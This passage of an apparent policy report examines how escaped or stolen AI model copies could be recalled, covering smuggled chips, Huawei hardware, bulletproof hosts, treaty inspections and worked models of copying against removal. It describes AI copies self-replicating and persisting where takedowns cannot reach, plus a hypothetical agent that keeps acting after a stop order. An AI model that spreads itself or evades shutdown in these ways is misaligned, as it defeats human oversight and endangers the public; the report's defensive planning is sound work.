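|---|---|---|
| Data centre with smuggled chips | Export controls, which the owner has already got round; Nvidia's audits of its customers | Action by local authorities; refusing parts and support |
| Data centre with chips made outside US rules | Any check or licence built into American chips | Local law; the operator's own records; limits on memory and factory equipment |
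| Complaint-proof host | Abuse notices; identity checks | Seizing servers in a cooperative country; cutting network connections; sanctions, to some extent |
| Private or state cluster whose owner refuses | Voluntary takedowns; identity checks | Warrants against a private owner; blocked traffic and diplomatic pressure against a state |

### Smuggled accelerators

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers buy the chips through companies in other countries and send them on to China, where selling them is legal. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

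Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total in two ways. One method starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, subtracts some to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and adds an estimate of unnoticed smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Both give results in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' calculating speed.

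The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and the second about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. CNAS had estimated that smuggled chips made up only 6% of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024, but smugglers appear to have moved more chips in 2025, and faster ones.

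The table gives the estimates as numbers of chips, with 90% ranges in brackets. Aqib Zakaria made his for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | |
| Zakaria | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

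The medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's grey-market method borrows CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and chose about a quarter, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched public records for individual cases and found only 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions. It counted only chips that the documents named, and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

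The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun and Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro. Super Micro is not a defendant. Prosecutors say the three conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Epoch counts this as roughly 80,000 chips, although the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth arrived.

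Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Sun pleaded guilty in October (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). According to the indictment, a US Commerce Department officer went to inspect some of the servers in December 2025, but they were already in China and Sun had helped set up dummies in their place. A location check that required a signed reply would probably have exposed the trick, because a dummy has no secret key to sign with.

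Prosecutions like this come too late to help with a recall. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles such cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years. But their records may show who bought a particular group of chips, which would help investigators if a copy later turned up on one of them.

### How many copies those chips could run

H100-equivalents measure speed, but whether a copy can run at all depends on memory. The number of chips is therefore a better starting point. Suppose that all 466,000 chips in Epoch's median estimate have 80 gigabytes of memory, like an H100, and that each copy is the trillion-weight, 1,000-gigabyte model from the earlier examples. Two eight-chip servers have 1,280 gigabytes between them, which leaves some working memory:

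466,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 29,000 copies

Epoch's range for the number of chips implies between 13,000 and 68,000 copies. This assumes that every chip works, sits in a suitable server and is used for nothing else. The estimate is too low in one respect, because many of the smuggled chips are B200s, and eight of those are enough to hold the model. Each copy can also work on many tasks at once, so there could be many more agents than copies.

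Chinese companies bought these chips for their own work, and an escaped copy would probably get to use very few of them. But even a thousandth of them could run 29 copies, so smuggled hardware matters even if the estimate is rough.

Most of these companies presumably don't want a stranger's AI system on their servers either, but reporting one to its American developer would mean admitting that they have the chips. A developer or government that wants their help could promise not to use such reports in export cases. American prosecutors might dislike that promise, but without it the companies may never report a copy.

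Attestation alone does not expose smuggled chips, because they are genuine Nvidia chips with genuine keys. A key server that accepts only chips on an approved list would still reject them.

### Huawei and chips made outside US rules

American chip rules have even less effect on chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed.

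China's share of the world's AI computing power is still modest. Epoch's customs data suggest that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of its world estimate of 20 million, but China's figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

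Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, so the 2026 output would equal only 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship.

Those figures are reassuring about China's ability to train the most advanced models, but less reassuring about escaped copies. The 950PR, the version that makes up half of Huawei's 2026 output, has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100. Ten of them have as much memory as sixteen H100s and could hold the trillion-weight model, though they would run it more slowly. The inference software would also have to support Huawei's chips, whose programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's. That might delay a copy built for Nvidia hardware, but Chinese companies are already adapting models to them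 for their own use.

Some of these data centres are large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the United States. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips for inference at another site in the region, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

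An American operating licence would not stop any of these chips, and Nvidia's location software doesn't run on them. Even so, a Chinese cloud company can isolate a machine as quickly as Amazon can, and its government can order it to. Chinese law also requires cloud companies to verify their customers' real names, which American law does not. But a Chinese provider might not believe a complaint from an American developer, or might not act on it in time, particularly if the developer was unwilling to share evidence about its own model.

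### Hosts that sell protection from complaints

Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, promise to ignore abuse complaints. Their usual customers are ransomware gangs and fraudsters. A takedown notice to one of these companies is likely to achieve nothing, or to warn the customer. Identity checks don't help either, because the company doesn't want to know who is paying.

Governments have tried sanctions, with mixed results. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025, but the security company Recorded Future found that Stark had moved its network resources to related companies, taken a new name and continued business with little interruption. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host, which then moved some of its operations to a British company called Hypercore. The American and British governments did not sanction Hypercore until November.

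Seizures have had more immediate effects. In February 2025, Dutch police took 127 servers of the Russian host Zservers offline in Amsterdam, about a day after the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the company. That November, they seized about 250 physical servers belonging to another host, shutting down thousands of virtual servers. The police could act in both cases because the servers were in the Netherlands, regardless of how the companies responded to complaints.

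In January 2026, Microsoft took the RedVDS marketplace offline through court cases in the United States and Britain, with help from the German authorities. RedVDS sold criminals cheap virtual computers that ran on servers it rented from ordinary hosting companies in several countries. This is encouraging for a recall, because a seller that ignores complaints may depend on a larger provider that answers them.

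Another approach is to persuade the networks that carry a host's traffic to disconnect it. When two of them cut off the Californian host McColo in November 2008, worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but returned to its old level within about four months. Disconnection also works only if every network agrees to it. Recorded Future reported in November 2025 that a German network company was still carrying much of Aeza's traffic, months after the United States imposed sanctions on Aeza.

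Escaped copies might be easier to remove from bulletproof hosts than criminals have been, because the copies need hardware that is expensive to replace. A host can change its name in an afternoon and easily replace a cheap server. But Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia B300 accelerator at about $40,000, so police who seize an eight-chip server take at least $320,000 worth of equipment. Most bulletproof hosts rent out ordinary servers, which are too slow to run a large model usefully. Investigators may still find a copy's harness or stored weights on those servers, so these hosts are worth searching even if they never buy an accelerator.

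### Owners who refuse

A company that owns its accelerators may want to keep a copy running because the copy earns money or does useful work. If the company is in a country with functioning courts and the weights are stolen, the police can get a warrant and remove the machines. In Britain, the proposed amendment on data-centre shutdowns would also let a minister order the data centre to close. The owner's lawyers can delay this, and the copy could do damage in the meantime, but the authorities can shut down the copy there without the owner's agreement.

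A cluster that belongs to a foreign government is much harder to deal with. No outside court can send police into it, and the government may deny having the copy. An intelligence agency that has stolen a model might keep it under close control, in which case the developer faces espionage but the copy is unlikely to spread. It is more worrying if the government wrongly believes it has the copy under control.

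Other countries could block network traffic from the cluster, which would limit attacks from addresses they had identified. Suppliers could also refuse to maintain it. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Refusing maintenance may degrade a large cluster over several years but would do little to stop a few servers within a month.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, one of the plans that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* compares, relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. The target might mistake sabotage for the start of a war. A state might take that risk to stop a rival from building a vastly more powerful system, but it seems unlikely to do so over an escaped copy running on eight chips.

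*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three responses to an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective. The explosions and the shutdown would also do enormous harm to the people they were supposed to protect. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis.

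### Closing the gap by agreement

Governments that cannot inspect each other's data centres today could agree to allow inspections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists the techniques that a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work would need and rates how ready each one is, from "low" (no working prototype) to "high" (no remaining technical obstacle). Several of the simplest techniques are rated "high", so the main obstacle to them is political.

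One of these is a register of chips, based on what manufacturers and distributors know about their shipments. It would have to include chips they have already sold. Much of the registration would be simple, because Epoch estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The owners of smuggled chips would be much less willing to take part. An amnesty might bring some of them in, but it would reward people for breaking the export rules.

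A more demanding proposal, which the paper rates as medium, is to move AI chips into a small number of declared data centres. This would help a recall more than the register alone. If AI chips were allowed only at declared sites, inspectors could act against any cluster found elsewhere without proving what it was running. The burden would fall on universities, hospitals and small companies that prefer to keep their servers in their own buildings.

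Inspectors would then visit the declared sites to check that the chips were there. As the Super Micro case suggests, they should test the chips and not just count the boxes. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips, 800 of them are missing or fake, and inspectors test 50 at random. The chance that they find at least one problem is:

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 98%

If only eight chips are missing, enough for one copy of a large model, the chance drops to:

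1 − 0.9992⁵⁰ ≈ 4%

Occasional visits could uncover large-scale diversion but would usually miss a single server. Continuous monitoring with cameras or resident inspectors, which also gets a high rating, would make it harder to remove a server. Neither method would reveal an escaped copy running on a chip that had never left its rack.

Satellites and electricity records could help find undeclared sites, but only large ones. Epoch used satellite images and cooling equipment, among other evidence, to estimate that the computers at Huawei's Horinger site have 170 megawatts of power available. A site that large is hard to hide. An eight-chip B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home, and would not be detectable by satellite.

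Controls at chip factories would affect future supply. Advanced chips come from a few dozen very expensive plants, so governments could watch for new ones, inspect existing ones and limit the equipment and materials they receive. The paper gives a high rating to watching for new plants, a medium rating to inspecting existing ones, and a low rating to verifying that new chips contain the required control features, the step an operating licence would depend on.

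The paper also describes a complete pause in producing new AI chips. Rival states could verify this fairly easily, because they would only have to confirm that plants were not making any AI chips. But a pause would leave every existing chip in use.

Memory is another point of control, because Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that China cannot yet make in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made supplies, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. However, Huawei's 950PR chip appears to use a slower, more common type of memory, so controls on the fast type would not stop Huawei from making chips that can run a finished model.

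Any agreement also has to say how big a cluster must be before monitoring begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian organisation where the paper's three writers work, suggested a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in a draft treaty in November 2025. This is extremely low by the standards of AI training, and would cover a single server with eight B200s, which comes to about 18 H100-equivalents. It would exempt a server with eight H100s. It would also exempt ten of Huawei's 950PRs, which come to about five H100-equivalents but can hold the trillion-weight model.

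A limit based on memory would work better against escaped copies. At 1,000 gigabytes, it would cover both the B200 server and the ten Huawei chips. It should count only memory attached to accelerators, because otherwise it would also cover many ordinary servers with large amounts of standard memory. Smaller models could still run on hardware below the limit, and lowering it far enough to catch them would require inspectors to visit thousands of university laboratories and small firms.

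## A worked recall with all measures combined

Suppose a developer discovers that a stolen model is running on 1,000 machines it does not control. Every figure here is invented, because nobody has yet carried out and measured such a recall. The table lists the assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at the alarm | 1,000 | Real investigators would not know the total |
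| Location of a small model's copies | 700 in cooperating clouds, 200 on consumer hardware, 100 in noncompliant data centres | A guess |
| Location of a large model's copies | 900 in cooperating clouds, 100 in noncompliant data centres | A guess; the model needs a full accelerator server, so no home machine can run it |
| Cloud copies that providers find each week | Half of those remaining | Probably optimistic without good leads |
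| Copies that anyone removes elsewhere | None | Pessimistic; police and internet providers would find some |
| Growth | Copies double every month | A guess |
| Growth with identity checks | Copies double every three months | A guess, and generous to the checks |

### Four weeks of takedowns

The small model has 700 copies in cooperating clouds. Providers halve that number four times:

700 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 44

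The providers have removed 94% of the copies they could reach, but 344 copies remain in total, including the 300 on home machines and in noncompliant data centres. If the providers then stop searching and the remaining copies double every month, there will be 1,000 again after about a month and a half. By comparison, the Emotet botnet took about ten months to return after its takedown.

The recall works better on the large model because more of its copies are in clouds. After four weeks, 56 of the 900 cloud copies remain, bringing the total to 156. The number of copies takes 2.7 months to get back to 1,000.

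Now suppose that every accelerator in a cooperating data centre needs an operating licence, which none does today, and that the authority lets all the licences lapse. With 30-day licences, the last chips would stop two days after the fourth week of takedowns. Providers would already have found 844 cloud copies of the large model by then, so the lapse would stop only the remaining 56. That is a small benefit for switching off every cooperating accelerator, and the 100 copies in noncompliant data centres would keep running. A lapse would help more if detection were poor. If providers found only a tenth of the remaining copies each week, 590 would still be running in clouds after four weeks, and the lapse would stop all of them.

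Identity checks slow the regrowth. If they lengthen the doubling time from one month to three, each return to 1,000 takes three times as long.

| Measures used in the first month | Copies left | Months to return to 1,000 | Months with identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, takedowns | 344 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Small model, takedowns and licence lapse | 300 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Large model, takedowns | 156 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
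| Large model, takedowns and licence lapse | 100 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

The last column overstates how much the customer checks help, particularly for the small model, because a copy that breaks into a home computer never has to open an account. The last row also assumes that the authority starts issuing licences again. If it did not, the 100 copies could spread only to noncompliant hardware, but hospitals and businesses would also lose the use of their accelerators, and they could not manage without them for long.

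### Removal against copying

These sums assume that the copies don't multiply during the four weeks when providers search for them, and that providers then remove none while the copies multiply. In a real recall, both would happen at once. The number of copies in each place would be multiplied every week by 1 + *b* − *d*, where *b* is the weekly copying rate and *d* is the weekly removal rate, calculated separately for each place. Doubling every four weeks means that *b* is about 0.19, because 1.19⁴ is about 2.

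Suppose new copies start in the same kind of place as the copy that made them. For the small model, the number of copies in clouds then falls by 31% a week, while the number elsewhere grows by 19%. After four weeks there are roughly 160 copies in clouds and 600 elsewhere, or 760 in all. The total never drops below about 735, and it passes 1,000 in the seventh week even though providers keep searching.

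These results follow because the number of copies falls permanently only if copies are removed faster than they are made everywhere, including where no measure reaches. Fast removal in one place can't make up for no removal in another, because the copies that aren't removed keep multiplying and eventually outnumber all the rest.

Copies out of reach are a problem even if they start new ones only in cooperating clouds. If the 300 copies on home machines and in noncompliant data centres did this, they would add 57 cloud copies a week. The number in clouds would settle at about 184, where removals match arrivals, and providers would have to take down about 92 copies a week indefinitely.

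Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express the same balance as an equation for a population of AI agents:

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

Here *N* is the number of active agents, and τ is the average time an attempt to add more takes. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds κ agents on average, and μ is the share of agents lost during τ. The population shrinks when μ is greater than κ*q*. For example, if an attempt takes a week, one in ten succeeds, and each success adds two agents, defenders have to remove more than 20% of the agents each week.

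The equation describes agents that work alone. If they share discoveries and divide up the work, their chance of success rises with their number, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. This can create a critical population size, below which a population dies out and above which it grows. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs to succeed in 20% to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the critical size is about 463.

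On those figures, cutting 1,000 copies to 344 would be enough to make the rest dwindle. But a recall could not count on this, because the model assumes that every agent runs the same risk of removal. Copies in noncompliant data centres may run almost no risk, and without losses there is no critical size to fall below. The critical size is also very sensitive to how much the agents gain from working together. Doubling that gain would lower the critical size from 463 to 86.

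Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that it predicts real populations. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem but has published results on security tasks only for groups of up to 16. Their argument is still a good reason to cut communication between copies early, including improvised channels like the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

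### The assumption that matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the small model, with copying and removal going on together.

| Change | Copies after 4 weeks | Copies after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 2,427 |
| Providers find 75% of cloud copies a week instead of 50% | 628 | 2,419 |
| Only 150 copies start out of reach instead of 300 | 493 | 1,220 |
| Identity checks slow doubling to every 12 weeks | 448 | 604 |
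| Defenders also remove 20% a week outside the clouds | 447 | 274 |

Better detection in clouds makes almost no difference by the twelfth week. Slower copying helps far more, but the total number of copies is rising again by then. It keeps falling only in the last row, where defenders each week remove 20% of the copies on home machines and in noncompliant data centres, just above the 19% that copying adds. So the most important assumption is how fast removal is relative to copying in the places that are hardest to reach.

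Removing 20% of 300 copies means clearing 60 machines in the first week, which would take many search warrants. If identity checks did slow copying to 6% a week everywhere, removing 7%, or 21 machines, would be enough. The checks would therefore be most useful alongside police work and clean-up by internet providers, because they would reduce the number of machines those efforts have to clear.

The copying rate is also the figure with the least evidence. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagined a wave of self-replicating AI systems that began in mid-2026 and reached about 100,000 copies by November. If the wave had started with 1,000 copies in June, the number would have doubled about every three weeks. Growth then slows in the scenario, and there are about a million copies by April 2027. The scenario is fiction, and November 2026 passed without any known wave like it, but its growth rate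 is close to the one assumed here.

### Delay before the first takedown

The example so far assumes that providers start work as soon as the developer raises the alarm, but governments and companies might need days to agree on what was happening. Each week of delay would raise the small model's starting number by 19%. After one week there would be 1,190 copies, 357 of them out of reach. A week is a realistic delay, since OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the Hugging Face break-in began.

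Governments have practised for AI emergencies since at least 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour exercise with dozens of AI experts. The exercise dealt with sharing information and coordinating with industry, according to SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA*.

*Infinite Potential*, a RAND paper by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes the closest exercise to a recall. They ran it four times from spring 2025, with current and former officials and analysts playing the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

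The players favoured moves to deter further aggression, for example around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if the culprit was a rogue AI. They did not think the United States could do both. They also said it had no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and doubted that it could switch off selected systems without switching off far more.

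The organisers wrote the one-week gap into the script, so the exercise does not show how long attribution would take. It suggests, though, that a recall should not wait for attribution. A cloud provider needs to know which machine is running a copy, but not who started it. The players listed isolating suspect data centres among the steps worth taking whoever was to blame. Attribution matters more for the 100 copies in noncompliant data centres, where a government has to decide whether to ask the country concerned for help or treat it as an opponent. The players wanted a private channel to China set up in advance for that purpose.

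European officials struggled even to decide whether they faced a crisis in table-top exercises run by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) and reported in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, criminals misused a fictional AI model that the government had helped to fund. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

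Halfway through, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, and the officials lost most of the influence they had through the first developer. Officials running a recall would lose influence in the same way if the escaped model were open-weight. Anyone could download it and start a new copy, so removing the escaped copies would not keep the number down for long.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on seven "Societal Warfare" games also found that players struggled to attribute attacks in time to respond. The games simulated a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about escaped copies.

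Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately rehearsing for an AI system that attacks infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. These rehearsals would be more useful for a recall if cloud providers took part, since their staff would have to do most of the work.

All the government exercises were discussions, so they show what officials would want to know and where they would disagree, but not how many copies a real search would find. Somani and colleagues add that governments and developers have no agreed criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone notices.

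### Deciding that no copy is left

At some point the searchers stop finding copies. This could mean that none remain, or that the remaining ones are hard to find. If one copy is left and the searchers have a chance *p* of finding it in any week, the chance that they find nothing for *w* weeks is:

(1 − *p*)ʷ

If *p* is 50%, there is a 3% chance that a surviving copy would go unnoticed for five weeks. If *p* is 5%, the chance is 77%, and the searchers would have to find nothing for 59 weeks to bring it below 5%. For a copy on a disconnected drive, *p* is practically zero, so waiting longer doesn't help.

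The last copies are likely to be the hardest to find, because searchers find the easy ones first. Suppose that 35 of the 700 cloud copies run under confidential computing, and that each week providers find only 5% of those still running. Even if no copy multiplied, about 15 of the 35 would still be running after 16 weeks, by which time providers would almost certainly have found all the others. A watch based on the average detection rate would end far too early.

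Investigators can estimate how many copies they are missing by having two teams search separately, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 60 copies and the other 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team has found two thirds of the first team's copies, so its 50 are probably about two thirds of all copies, which makes the total about 75. Together the teams have found 70, so about five are missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams rely on the same records, and it leaves out any copy that neither team could have found.

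They can also measure *p* directly by placing harmless test files with providers that agree and recording how many the searchers find each week. A government exercise could do this before any emergency.

The strongest evidence that no copies remain would be a complete record of how they spread. If network logs record every transfer large enough to contain the weights, and investigators have traced each one to a machine they have since cleaned, an unknown copy is unlikely. This might be possible for a large model that spent a few days at two or three cloud providers. Home computers and noncompliant data centres seldom provide such logs.

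A provider's claim that it has stopped a copy also needs checking. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military system whose main screen shows a stop order as confirmed while one of its agents keeps issuing instructions through another service. The article proposes using independent records to confirm that a stop order worked. In a recall, the network company could check that a supposedly isolated machine had stopped sending traffic.

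The same article describes a successful stop. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a security test, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the institute controlled the machines and knew where they were.

Gruetzemacher thinks the surest way to remove the threat is to keep some containment measures indefinitely or to replace the affected equipment. He doubts anyone would do this after a disaster that was short of existential. He also suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal work.

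The more disruption a measure causes, the sooner it should probably end. Providers could search for the stolen files and share lists of suspect accounts for years, while a general licence lapse could hardly last more than days. The monitoring period should restart each time the authorities relax a measure, because a dormant copy may become active only when it can get computing power. With a 5% weekly chance of detection, monitoring would have to continue for at least 59 weeks without a detection after the last change.

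Most recalls would probably end without proof that every copy had gone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) uses "bounded" for events that cause great damage and are difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" for those that are maximally severe and permanent. If the large model's copies had caused great damage and 100 were still running in noncompliant data centres, "bounded" would describe the situation better than "recalled". An honest public statement would give separate results for each kind of place, such as no copies found in cooperating clouds for 59 weeks and about 100 still running elsewhere.
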